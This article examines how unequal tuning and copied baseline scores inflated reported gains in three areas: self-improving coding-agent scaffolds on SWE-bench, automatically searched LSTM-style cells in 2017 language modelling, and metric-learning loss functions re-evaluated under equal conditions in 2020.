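On all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Live-SWE-agent scored higher than mini-SWE-agent with each of four models. The standard errors below assume independent errors.

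| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 | 2.7 |

None of the four differences reaches two standard errors, but all are positive. They average 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.4, which is fairly good evidence of a small improvement. The cost per task hardly changed with three of the models and rose from $0.56 to $0.68 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

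The baseline is the weak point because Xia and colleagues ran their own agent but copied the mini-SWE-agent scores from earlier results. Other published scores for mini-SWE-agent with the same models differ by more than the gains. Against Vals AI's scores, the four gains would be 2.2, −0.6, 5.4 and 1.0 points, an average of 2.0. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives lower leaderboard scores, against which the gain would be 6.8 points with GPT-5-mini and 7.8 with Gemini 3 Pro. Different versions of mini-SWE-agent may explain part of this spread. Xia and colleagues could have avoided the problem by running both agents themselves.

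Xia and colleagues give no score for mini-SWE-agent on the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro. They compare Live-SWE-agent with SWE-agent, which has hand-designed tools for viewing and editing files. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Live-SWE-agent scored 45.8% and SWE-agent 43.6%, a lead of 2.2 points with a standard error of 2.6.

### A rerun with newer models

In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran both agents themselves as baselines for their new agent. They used five newer models and only the bug-fixing tasks, 436 from SWE-bench Verified and 107 from the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro.

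| Model | Verified: mini-SWE-agent | Verified: Live-SWE-agent | Pro: mini-SWE-agent | Pro: Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 72.5% | 55.1% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.4% | 67.4% | 44.9% | 40.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.6% | 74.3% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.2% | 72.2% | 57.9% | 52.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 75.5% | 72.7% | 48.6% | 55.1% |
| Average | 73.7% | 71.8% | 50.5% | 51.4% |

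The gain has disappeared. Live-SWE-agent averaged 1.9 points lower than its starting agent on Verified (standard error about 1.3) and 0.9 points higher on Pro (standard error about 3).

Guo and colleagues also ran each agent five times on 50 Pro tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. Live-SWE-agent averaged 45.2% and mini-SWE-agent 42.4%. But in a single run for another experiment, also on 50 Pro tasks with this model, mini-SWE-agent led 44% to 40%. Differences this small can reverse from run to run.

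Xia and colleagues expected stronger models to benefit more from writing their own tools. The rerun suggests they benefit less, perhaps because newer models can already edit well enough through the shell, as Liu and Han's results suggest. The original gain may still have been real for the models of late 2025.

### The comparison with earlier self-improving agents

Xia and colleagues also compared Live-SWE-agent with SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine on the 60 Verified tasks from the three-way comparison by Wang and colleagues. They reused the scores from that comparison.

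| System | Starting agent | Tasks solved out of 60 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA's method | Darwin Gödel Machine's | 30 | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own | 32 | 53.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Darwin Gödel Machine's | 34 | 56.7% |
| Live-SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | 39 | 65.0% |

The systems were tested on the same tasks, probably with the same model. The three searches solved tasks with GPT-5-mini, and Live-SWE-agent's 65.0% is close to the 63.0% it scored with that model on the full test. It leads the Huxley-Gödel Machine by five tasks, slightly less than one standard error.

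The three searches, however, began at 40% on these tasks. Live-SWE-agent started from mini-SWE-agent, which would probably have solved about 60% (36 of the 60) without writing any tools, based on its full-test rate with GPT-5-mini. Much of Live-SWE-agent's lead may therefore come from its better starting agent.

Xia and colleagues emphasize that their agent needed no prior search, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231 hours and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 512. This is a practical advantage, but mini-SWE-agent has it too. To compare the two approaches to self-improvement, researchers would have to start all three agents from mini-SWE-agent.

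### Tool creation or extra prompting

The mini-SWE-agent prompt is not tuned for high scores, so almost any sensible addition might help. Xia and colleagues partly tested this with an ablation on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Version | Tools created per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, with neither change | 0 | 62.0% |
| Tool instructions in the initial prompt only | 2.92 | 64.0% |
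| Tool instructions and the message after each step | 3.28 | 76.0% |

The initial instructions led the agent to create almost three tools per task, yet it solved only one more task than before. When a message after each step was added, the agent created few additional tools but solved six more tasks. If the tools were responsible, most of the gain should have come with the first change. Perhaps the later tools were better suited to their tasks, as Xia and colleagues believe, or perhaps it helps a model to pause and review its work after each step, whether or not it then writes a tool. A version with a reflection message that doesn't mention tools would help separate these explanations, but the ablation doesn't include one.

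The sample is also too small to support firm conclusions. The full gain of 14 points has a standard error of about 9 points and is almost three times the gain on all 500 tasks.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, offer indirect evidence. They kept the model and prompts fixed and gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex either their usual tools, only bash, or only a tool for running code. The choice affected cost, but success rates were statistically tied. People had supplied these tools, so tools made for a specific task could still help, but the result makes the extra prompting a more plausible cause.

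GPT-5-Nano showed the clearest effect of any one model, and it was harmful. Its solve rate on the same 50 tasks fell from 44% to 14% when it had to consider writing its own tools, because it misunderstood their purpose and often got stuck in a loop.

### Harness-policy optimization

Wei and colleagues, mainly at Microsoft Research, also started from mini-SWE-agent, but they ran a search. Their method alternates between two steps. In the first, a model studies the agent's failures and proposes six changes to the scaffold, one after another, and the program keeps the best version. In the second, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights by rewarding successful attempts. ("Harness" here means the scaffold, and "policy" means the model.)

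The search used 2,484 training tasks from other collections, so the benchmarks below are held-out tests. Each score is the average of three test runs with the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

| What changed | Verified, 500 tasks | Multilingual, 300 tasks | Pro V2, 642 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (mini-SWE-agent) | 61.0% | 54.2% | 58.3% |
| Scaffold, edited by the same model | 65.2% | 54.3% | 60.7% |
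| Scaffold, edited by Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.1% | 56.5% | 64.8% |
| Weights | 67.5% | 56.3% | 61.8% |
| Scaffold and weights, with the model editing its own scaffold | 69.5% | 59.7% | 65.2% |

The headline gain, from 61.0% to 69.5%, includes retraining, so it isn't directly comparable to gains from agents that edit only their scaffolds. When Wei and colleagues put the original model into the final scaffold, it scored 64.5%, a gain of 3.5 points.

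The second and third rows can be compared directly. When the model edited its own scaffold, it gained 4.2 points on Verified but almost nothing on Multilingual. When the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did the editing, the gain on Verified was 8.1 points. The standard error of this gain is only about 3 points by the single-run formula, and averaging three runs makes it smaller. But the three runs all test the result of the same search, so they don't show how much the gain would vary if the search were repeated.

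The edits fixed practical faults. For example, one scaffold that the combined method produced with Opus proposing the edits warns the model before it runs out of steps, rejects empty submissions, and recovers the agent's changes if the submitted patch is malformed. So even mini-SWE-agent had been losing some usable work with this model. Another hand-designed agent might already avoid those losses, but Wei and colleagues didn't test one with the same model.

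### Why a small gain can be better evidence

The gain from a search can be split into two parts:

final − start = (hand-designed − start) + (final − hand-designed)

People had already achieved the first part of the improvement, so only the second part goes beyond existing human design. In the table, the hand-designed agent is Anthropic's two-tool agent for the Darwin Gödel Machine and mini-SWE-agent for the others.

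| System and model | Total gain | Already achieved by people | Beyond the hand-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 30.0 | about 29 | about 1 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, GPT-5-mini | 8.2 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Live-SWE-agent, GPT-5-mini | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Live-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Scaffold edited by Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |

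The Darwin Gödel Machine's total gain is about six times Live-SWE-agent's largest gain, but almost all of it repeats improvements people had already made. The same is probably true of most of SICA's 36-point gain, though its test conditions make an exact calculation impossible.

A competitive start doesn't make a result reliable by itself, since Live-SWE-agent's gain didn't hold up with newer models. The 8.1-point gain is stronger evidence that an automated search can improve on a good hand-designed agent, because it is larger and the search didn't use the test tasks.

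### Less headroom, or harder improvements

A good method might look weak when it starts from a strong agent, because there are fewer failures left to fix. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) tested this by having five models improve scaffolds of different strengths. To correct for the difference in remaining failures, they divided each gain by the gap between the starting score and 100%. Each row averages 45 runs, scored on held-out tasks. GAIA contains questions for general assistants, and Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks.

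| Benchmark | Starting agent | Starting score | Gain in points | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Non-working stub | 0% | 31.0 | 31.0% |
| GAIA | OpenCode | 47.5% | 8.6 | 16.3% |
| GAIA | Research agent with tools | 59.6% | 0.9 | 2.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | Non-working stub | 0% | 30.9 | 30.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Shell loop | 24.1% | 10.0 | 13.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 38.0% | 1.2 | 1.9% |

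The gains shrink much faster than the room for improvement, apparently because the easy improvements run out early. On Terminal-Bench, the OpenCode starting agent failed 62% of the tasks, yet the searches gained only 1.2 points. The unmodified OpenCode agent scored 60.7% in another part of the study, so a score well above 38.0% was possible.

Ursekar and colleagues also ran five existing agents unmodified. In the main experiment, which started from weak agents, the best combination of model and coding agent beat the best existing agent on two of four benchmarks. On the other two, GAIA and Terminal-Bench, it scored about 45%, while the best existing agent scored 51% and 61% respectively.

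On SWE-bench Pro, mini-SWE-agent also left room for improvement. In five repeated runs by Guo and colleagues, it solved an average of 42.4% of the tasks per run and 58% in at least one run, so solving those tasks consistently could have added more than 15 points. Their hand-designed agent, which adds test writing and debugging to mini-SWE-agent, averaged 59.4% on the 107 Pro tasks, 8.9 points higher than mini-SWE-agent.

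Much of the gain in some other searches also comes from greater consistency. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) examines a scaffold search that added 25 points on a legal classification test. About 21 of those points came from tasks that the original agent had solved at least once in 64 attempts. When each agent had 64 attempts at each task, the new scaffold's advantage shrank to 3 points.

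The more serious drawback of a strong start is that confirming a small gain takes many tasks. Near a score of 70%, a 3-point gain must be measured on almost 1,900 tasks per agent to reach two standard errors, assuming independent errors. That is nearly four times as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified contains.

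## Language modelling in 2017: a re-tuned LSTM beat newer designs

Unequal tuning was a problem in machine learning long before coding agents, and the closest precedent comes from language modelling. In 2016, researchers at Google used an automated search to design part of a neural network and reported that it beat the usual hand-designed part. A year later, researchers at DeepMind tuned both in the same way and found that the automatically designed part no longer did better.

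Language models in 2017 were small, and researchers judged them by how well they predicted the next word of a text. The usual design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next. At every word it repeats the same calculation, called its cell, in which gates control how much old memory to keep and how much new information to add.

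The standard score is perplexity, for which *Megatron-LM* (2019) gives the formula:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ)

Here T is the number of words and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the actual word at position t. Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1,000, its perplexity is 100, the same as if each word had been one of 100 equally likely options.

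Most comparisons used two small text collections. Penn Treebank has about 900,000 training words from news articles and WikiText-2 has 2 million from Wikipedia, according to *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019). A network with 24 million parameters can easily memorize so little text. To prevent this, researchers use regularization, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They have to choose how much dropout to apply and where, and these choices can change the score more than a new cell design does.

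### A cell designed by automated search

By 2016, papers had reported lower perplexities for several newer designs than for the LSTM. The recurrent highway network, a human-designed model that updates its memory several times per word, reached a perplexity of 65.4 on Penn Treebank. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) reported 64.0 for a network of similar size found by automated search, and 62.4 for a larger one.

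1. A controller, itself a small neural network, proposes a cell. It fills in a tree of steps, choosing at each one whether to add or multiply the inputs and which function to apply to the result.
2. The program trains a language model with this cell for 35 passes through the training text.
3. The program measures the model's perplexity on separate validation text.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller so that it proposes cells with low perplexity more often.

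The controller could try 15,000 of roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells. Zoph and Le then took the best cell and ran a second search over its learning rate, dropout rates and other training settings.

Zoph and Le's search is much like the search for a better coding agent, except that the controller doesn't redesign itself. It also relied on existing human design. Zoph and Le modelled the memory in their tree on the LSTM's, and they note that the first few steps of the winning cell resemble an LSTM. The Darwin Gödel Machine similarly arrived at an editing tool that people had already built.

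For the main comparison, Zoph and Le copied LSTM scores from other papers, and the best was a perplexity of 68.5. They trained an LSTM themselves only for a side test on predicting single characters, where the new cell scored 1.228 bits per character and the LSTM 1.243 (lower is better). So the new cell's 6.1-point lead in the main comparison, 62.4 against 68.5, could have come from the cell, the training settings or both.

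### The same tuning for three designs

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, separated these explanations. They put the LSTM, the recurrent highway network and the architecture-search cell into one codebase and compared them at equal sizes of 10 or 24 million parameters. They tuned the settings for each with Vizier, Google's automatic tuner, which uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next.

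The tuner controlled the learning rate, the weight decay, three dropout rates (four for deep LSTMs) and the division of parameters between the word representations and the cell. Even with so few settings, it needed thousands of trials before the results settled. For one four-layer LSTM, it ran about 1,500. Melis and colleagues estimate that trying every combination on a coarse grid would have taken nearly 8,000 trials and still given a slightly worse result. But they assume five values for each of six settings, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625 trials.

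The table shows test perplexities before and after re-tuning. For the LSTM, the re-tuned scores are the best of three depths.

| Dataset | Design | Earlier published score | Re-tuned, 10 million parameters | Re-tuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| Penn Treebank | Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 63.5 | 62.2 |
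| Penn Treebank | Architecture-search cell | 64.0 (25 million) | 62.7 | 59.7 |
| WikiText-2 | LSTM | 87.7 (22 million) | 69.1 | 65.9 |
| WikiText-2 | Recurrent highway network | – | 79.5 | 75.6 |
| WikiText-2 | Architecture-search cell | – | 75.9 | 69.8 |

Re-tuning moved the LSTM from last place to first on Penn Treebank. With 10 million parameters, it beat the published scores of both newer designs, which used more than twice as many parameters. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from different random starting points and concluded that a perplexity gap of 1.0 is reliable on these datasets. Most gaps in the re-tuned columns are larger than that.

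All three designs improved on Penn Treebank, but the LSTM improved most. Its score fell by 10.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the recurrent highway network and 4.3 for the architecture-search cell. Melis and colleagues think the newer designs had less to gain because their inventors had already tuned them, which is almost unavoidable while developing a model. Researchers rarely re-tune an older baseline, because they usually take its score from the literature.

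The LSTM did especially badly with settings chosen for a different dataset. When Melis and colleagues trained it on WikiText-2 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank, its perplexity was 76.3 instead of 65.9. Earlier papers had produced their WikiText-2 results with Penn Treebank settings. SWE-agent had a similar handicap when it was compared with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent, because it was configured for another model.

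Tuning explains only part of the improvement. The new LSTM also had connections that skip layers and an optional layer that compresses the output. The architecture-search cell was given both, but only the LSTM had a cap on one of its gates. Without the cap, the four-layer LSTM scored 61.3, worse than the architecture-search cell's 59.7. But a one-layer LSTM with the usual gates and only 10 million parameters scored 58.9, so an ordinary LSTM could still match the cell.

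### Better regularization for a standard LSTM

Independently and at about the same time, Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, reached perplexities of 57.3 on Penn Treebank and 65.8 on WikiText-2 with a standard three-layer LSTM whose settings they chose by trial and error. Their main addition was to randomly remove some of the connections that carry memory from one word to the next. They also averaged the network's weights over the later part of training.

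In their ablations, training without the removal of connections raised the perplexity on Penn Treebank from 57.3 to 68.9, about the same as the previous best published LSTM. That increase of 11.6 points is almost twice the architecture-search cell's lead over that earlier LSTM. Training without weight averaging gave a perplexity of 63.7.

This is strong evidence that earlier papers had underestimated the LSTM, but it does not compare the LSTM and the newer cell on equal terms. Only the DeepMind study tuned both, and Merity and colleagues did not retrain the newer cell with their techniques. They say that the connection-removing technique would also work on other recurrent networks, so the newer cell might have improved by several points as well.

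### How the architecture-search cell compared

The cell's advantage on Penn Treebank depends on which scores one compares:

- published scores at similar size: 69.0 − 64.0 = 5.0 points better than the LSTM
- re-tuned, one layer each: 59.5 − 59.7 = 0.2 points worse
- re-tuned, against the best of three LSTM depths: 58.3 − 59.7 = 1.4 points worse

The one-layer comparison is the fairest, because Melis and colleagues tried the cell at only one depth on the word-level datasets. It is a tie, so the search had found a cell about as good as the LSTM for this dataset and number of parameters. With 10 million parameters, however, the one-layer LSTM was ahead by 3.1 points.

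The cell did worse on data the search had not used. On WikiText-2, with one layer and 24 million parameters each, it was 3.9 points behind the LSTM. Melis and colleagues suggest it may have overfitted to Penn Treebank, but they caution that confirming this would require deeper versions. They did test a four-layer version on Enwik8, a much larger collection of Wikipedia text on which models predict single characters. It also did worse there, scoring 1.33 bits per character compared with 1.30 for a four-layer LSTM of the same size.

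An LSTM also beat the architecture-search cell on the secondary test, predicting single characters. In *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2018), a coarsely tuned LSTM with 13.8 million parameters scored 1.175 bits per character on Penn Treebank. The architecture-search cell had scored 1.214 with 16.3 million. But the paper advises against using this version of Penn Treebank as a benchmark, because it lacks capital letters, punctuation and numerals and contains only 10,000 different words.

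The best evidence for the cell comes from translation. Zoph and Le put it into Google's translation system, whose settings Google had tuned for LSTMs, and changed only the cell's size, to keep the amount of computation equal. The score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, rose by 0.5 points even though the tuning favoured the LSTM. This is a single result with no estimate of chance variation, but it suggests that the cell was useful beyond the dataset on which the search found it.

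### Random search as a baseline

Later papers on architecture search reported finding better cells with much less computation. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) presented ENAS in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*. In ENAS, all candidate cells share one set of weights, so the program doesn't have to train each from scratch. They reported a perplexity of 55.8 on Penn Treebank, 6.6 points better than the 2016 cell, and attributed the improvement entirely to the new cell's design.

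But DeepMind had already re-tuned the 2016 cell, bringing it from 62.4 to 59.7 with fewer than half as many parameters. At least 2.7 of the 6.6 points therefore did not require a new cell.

To show that the search itself mattered, Pham and colleagues picked one cell at random from the same set of possible designs. It scored 81.2, but a single random cell is a very weak baseline for a search that considers many. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, made a fairer comparison by giving random search the same set of possible cells as DARTS, a leading search method, and about the same computing time. Their program tried more than 300 random cells and stopped training the poor ones early. In another version, the random cells shared weights, as in ENAS.

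| Design | How people or programs chose it | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM of Merity and colleagues | By hand | 57.3 |
| The same LSTM, tuned automatically | By hand, with a search over settings | 56.3 |
| LSTM with a more flexible output layer | By hand | 54.4 |
| ENAS cell | Reinforcement learning | 56.3 published, 58.6 in a rerun |
| DARTS cell | Gradient-based search | 55.7 published, 55.9 in a rerun |
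| Best of 8 random cells | Random search in the DARTS paper | 59.4 |
| Best of over 300 random cells | Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| Random cells with shared weights | Random search, two runs | 55.5 and 56.5 |

(The 56.3 for ENAS is the published score that Li and Talwalkar cite, slightly worse than the 55.8 that Pham and colleagues report. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce it with the released code.)

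Random search did about as well as the specialized methods. Its two runs with shared weights differed by 1.0 point, more than the difference between DARTS and the tuned LSTM, so the table doesn't support a firm ranking of the searches. The table shows that much of the apparent benefit of a sophisticated search came from comparing it with one or eight random cells.

Merity and colleagues' hand-designed LSTM matched the published ENAS score after automatic tuning alone. The LSTM with the more flexible output layer beat every searched cell in the table, although Li and Talwalkar expect that the same output layer would improve their cell too.

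These results don't show that guided search is useless. Zoph and Le had found that their controller beat random search on a different set of possible cells. If people choose the set well, most cells in it may be decent, which leaves little for a guided search to add.

### Small datasets and later designs

The re-tuned LSTM's results refuted claims about particular designs on small datasets. Regularization matters most when a network can memorize its training text, so tuning it probably helped more on these datasets than it would on larger ones. On Enwik8, which has 90 million training characters, the LSTM and the recurrent highway network performed almost equally well after re-tuning.

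Melis and colleagues also did not beat the best published result there. Their LSTM scored 1.30 bits per character, while the recurrent highway network's inventors had reported 1.27 at the same size. Melis and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as long, which probably explains the shortfall, since the LSTM in the 2018 paper by Merity and colleagues reached 1.232. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may have favoured LSTMs, but they consider this less likely than unequal tuning in the original papers.

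Some new designs do beat a well-tuned LSTM. In *Mogrifier LSTM* (Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom, 2019), two of the same researchers and a new colleague let the current word and the memory adjust each other several times before entering the cell. They tuned this design and a plain LSTM with the same automatic tuner. With 24 million parameters each, the new design scored 51.0 on Penn Treebank and the plain LSTM scored 54.6. The 3.6-point gain is well above the 1.0 point they had considered reliable in 2017.

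Changes in training improved the plain LSTM's score from 58.3 to 54.6 in two years, so even the carefully tuned 2017 baseline was out of date by 2019. A 2019 paper that compared its new design with the 2017 score could have reported a gain of 3.7 points for a design no better than a plain LSTM.

The most important new design was the Transformer, which also appeared in 2017 and underlies today's coding agents. It uses earlier words directly instead of carrying a memory from word to word. On Penn Treebank, a version called Transformer-XL showed no visible advantage, scoring 54.5, almost the same as the 2019 LSTM. On Enwik8, it did better than an LSTM of similar size, scoring 1.06 bits per character to the LSTM's 1.195. Melis and colleagues copied the Transformer-XL scores from other researchers, so the two models weren't tuned equally. The Enwik8 gap also shrank to about 0.04 when both models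 could keep learning from the test text as they processed it.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) compared LSTMs with Transformers on a larger dataset, using the same training text and context length for both. LSTMs predicted words early in a passage as well as Transformers did, but fell behind on later words, where there is more preceding text to use. Tuning dropout rates on Penn Treebank could not have revealed this difference.

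The tuned LSTM remains useful as a baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses the DeepMind recipe for the LSTM that it compares with Transformers of different sizes. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), a redesigned LSTM predicted text better than Transformers trained with the same amount of computation, and this held across almost five orders of magnitude of computation.

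## Metric learning in 2020: equal conditions removed most of the reported progress

Three years after DeepMind re-tuned the LSTM, researchers at Cornell Tech and Facebook AI ran a similar check on 14 methods in metric learning, a branch of computer vision. Metric learning trains a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that can be treated as a point in space. Photos of the same bird species should land close together and photos of different species further apart, so a program can find similar images by looking for the nearest points. This works even for species not in the training data, and is also useful for image search and face verification.

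Most papers in the field propose a new loss function, a formula that measures how badly the points are arranged. Training adjusts the network to make the loss smaller. The two classic loss functions date from 2006:

contrastive loss = max(0, d_same − m₁) + max(0, m₂ − d_different)

triplet loss = max(0, d_same − d_different + m)

d_same is the distance between two images of the same class, d_different is the distance between images of different classes, and the researcher chooses the margins, m. The triplet loss measures both distances from the same image. If d_same is 0.50, d_different is 0.55 and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.05, and training moves the points until d_different exceeds d_same by 0.1.

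*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined four years of papers that claimed great advances, "often more than doubling the performance of decade-old methods". Published scores do show such jumps, for example on CUB200, a set of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. The scores below are Precision@1, the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. Several papers gave the contrastive loss a score of 26.4%. Multi-Similarity, a 2019 loss, scored 65.7%, according to a table of published results in *Learning Intra-Batch Connections for Deep Metric Learning* (2021).

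### Faults in the published comparisons

The online supplement to *A Metric Learning Reality Check* lists papers that compared methods unfairly. *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (2017) used the ResNet50 network for its own method, while the competing methods all used the weaker GoogleNet. Before any training on bird images, ResNet50 scored 48.7% on CUB200 and GoogleNet 41.1%, so the new method started almost 8 points ahead.

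Other papers used larger embeddings, which can hold more information about each image. *Ranked List Loss for Deep Metric Learning* (2019) used 512 or 1,536 numbers per image, while five of the six competing results used 64.

Most papers also had no validation set, meaning separate data for choosing settings. Researchers instead checked accuracy on the test images during training and reported the best result. The supplement lists many examples, including the Multi-Similarity paper. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) reports results for one method tuned both ways, which gives a rough idea of the effect. The method scored 72.6% on CUB200 without a validation set and 71.8% with one, and the differences on two other datasets were smaller. If this is typical, tuning on the test set inflated scores much less than switching networks did.

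Some accuracy measures were uninformative. One of them, normalized mutual information (NMI), compares automatically formed clusters with the true classes. A GoogleNet with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 23.6 on CUB200 but 81.2 on Stanford Online Products, because NMI tends to be high when a dataset has many classes. Precision@1 has a different weakness, since it ignores everything after the nearest neighbour. Musgrave and colleagues preferred a measure called MAP@R:

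MAP@R = (1/R) × Σ P(i), for i from 1 to R

R is the number of other images in the class. P(i) is the share of correct images among the first i results if result i is correct, and zero otherwise. With R = 10, a search scores 10% if only the first result is correct and 20% if only the first two are. Both searches score 100% on Precision@1.

The old baselines were also badly implemented. The 26.4% for the contrastive loss seems to come from a 2016 paper, and at least four later papers repeated it. GoogleNet reached a higher score, 41.1%, with no training on birds, although that test used a larger embedding. The 2016 implementation drew only N/2 pairs from each batch of N images, which would be 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. It also set the triplet loss margin to 1, while the best value is usually around 0.1.

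### Fifty trials for every method

Musgrave and colleagues gave all 14 methods the same network (BN-Inception), embedding size (128 numbers), batch size (32 images), optimizer, and image cropping. They then tuned each method separately on each of three datasets.

1. An automatic tuner tries 50 combinations of the loss function's own settings, such as its margins.
2. For each combination, the program divides the training classes into four parts. It trains four networks, leaving out a different part each time to use for validation.
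3. The program keeps the combination with the best average validation accuracy.
4. It repeats the training 10 times with those settings and measures accuracy on the test classes, which played no part in the tuning.

The search alone required training 8,400 networks. The table gives Precision@1 for the two classic losses and all the 2019 methods, with 95% intervals. To compute these scores, the program joined the four networks' embeddings into a single embedding of 512 numbers.

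| Method | Year | CUB200 (birds) | Cars196 (car models) | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 51.1% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 ± 0.3% | 81.8 ± 0.4% | 73.1 ± 0.2% |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 ± 0.3% | 79.1 ± 0.4% | 72.7 ± 0.3% |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 ± 0.3% | 85.4 ± 0.3% | 76.2 ± 0.3% |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 ± 0.3% | 78.5 ± 0.5% | 72.6 ± 0.3% |
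| Signal-to-noise contrastive | 2019 | 66.4 ± 0.6% | 82.0 ± 0.5% | 73.4 ± 0.1% |
| Multi-Similarity | 2019 | 65.0 ± 0.3% | 85.1 ± 0.3% | 74.5 ± 0.2% |
| Multi-Similarity with pair selection | 2019 | 67.7 ± 0.2% | 83.7 ± 0.3% | 75.1 ± 0.2% |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 ± 0.4% | 84.5 ± 0.3% | 76.1 ± 0.2% |

On the birds, the contrastive loss from 2006 scored highest of all 14 methods. On the other two datasets, ArcFace beat it by 3.7 and 3.1 points. The narrow intervals suggest that these leads are real under these conditions, but they are nowhere near a doubling. On CUB200, the advantage of Multi-Similarity with pair selection over the contrastive loss depends on which scores one compares:

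- published scores: 65.7 − 26.4 = +39.3 points
- equal conditions: 67.7 − 68.1 = −0.4 points

The study ran only one search per method and dataset, so the intervals don't include variation between searches. Even so, the results support the paper's conclusion that the newest losses are "marginally better than, and sometimes on par with, classic methods".

### Similar findings from Amazon and a university team

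In *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (2019), Amazon researchers Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju had already found that several older methods did much better than people believed. They tested 12 methods with the same batch size, used embeddings of 64 numbers for most of them, and tuned each method with a grid search. These are some of their results on Cars196.

| Method | Published score | Score under equal conditions |
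|---|---|---|
| Triplet with semi-hard selection | 51.5% | 60.9% |
| Lifted structure | 49.2% | 65.3% |
| Structured clustering | 58.1% | 73.3% |
| Margin | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| Proxy-softmax | 81.7% | 77.0% |

The rerun narrowed the range of published scores by raising the low ones and lowering the high ones. Proxy-softmax, the best method in the rerun, led the triplet loss by 16 points, down from 30 in the published scores. The gap was still large, and Fehérvári and colleagues concluded that future comparisons with this version of the triplet loss were unnecessary. Musgrave and colleagues point out that the Amazon study mainly covered methods from 2017 or earlier and did not address tuning on the test set.

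In *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) help explain why the triplet loss did so much worse in one study than in the other. They tested it with several ways of choosing triplets from a batch. On Stanford Online Products, it scored 67.9% with random triplets, 73.6% with semi-hard ones (where the wrong image is close, but not closer than the right one) and 77.4% with triplets chosen by distance. The formula was the same each time, so the choice of triplets alone can make the triplet loss a weak or strong baseline.

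Roth and colleagues compared 14 losses over five runs each and also found that the losses performed much more similarly than the literature suggests. Weights & Biases' *Understanding what works (and why) in Deep Metric Learning*, an article about their study, goes further and says that most improvements fall within the standard deviations. That claim is too strong for Stanford Online Products, where the margin loss scored 78.4% and the contrastive loss 73.2%, with standard deviations of 0.1 or less.

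### Objections to the fixed settings

A re-evaluation that fixes the network, learning rate and embedding size may favour methods that happen to suit those settings. Musgrave and colleagues reply in their supplement that there is no theoretical reason why changing any of them would benefit one method more than another. They add that tuning settings on speculation would make the search too large.

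The reply is reasonable about cost but weaker about fairness. Roth and colleagues found that embedding size affected losses differently and that the usual 128 numbers put some at a disadvantage. On Stanford Online Products, the margin loss did very well in their study but came last of the 14 methods in the study by Musgrave and colleagues, with 71.0%. The two studies used different networks and ways of choosing pairs, so neither ranking should count as final.

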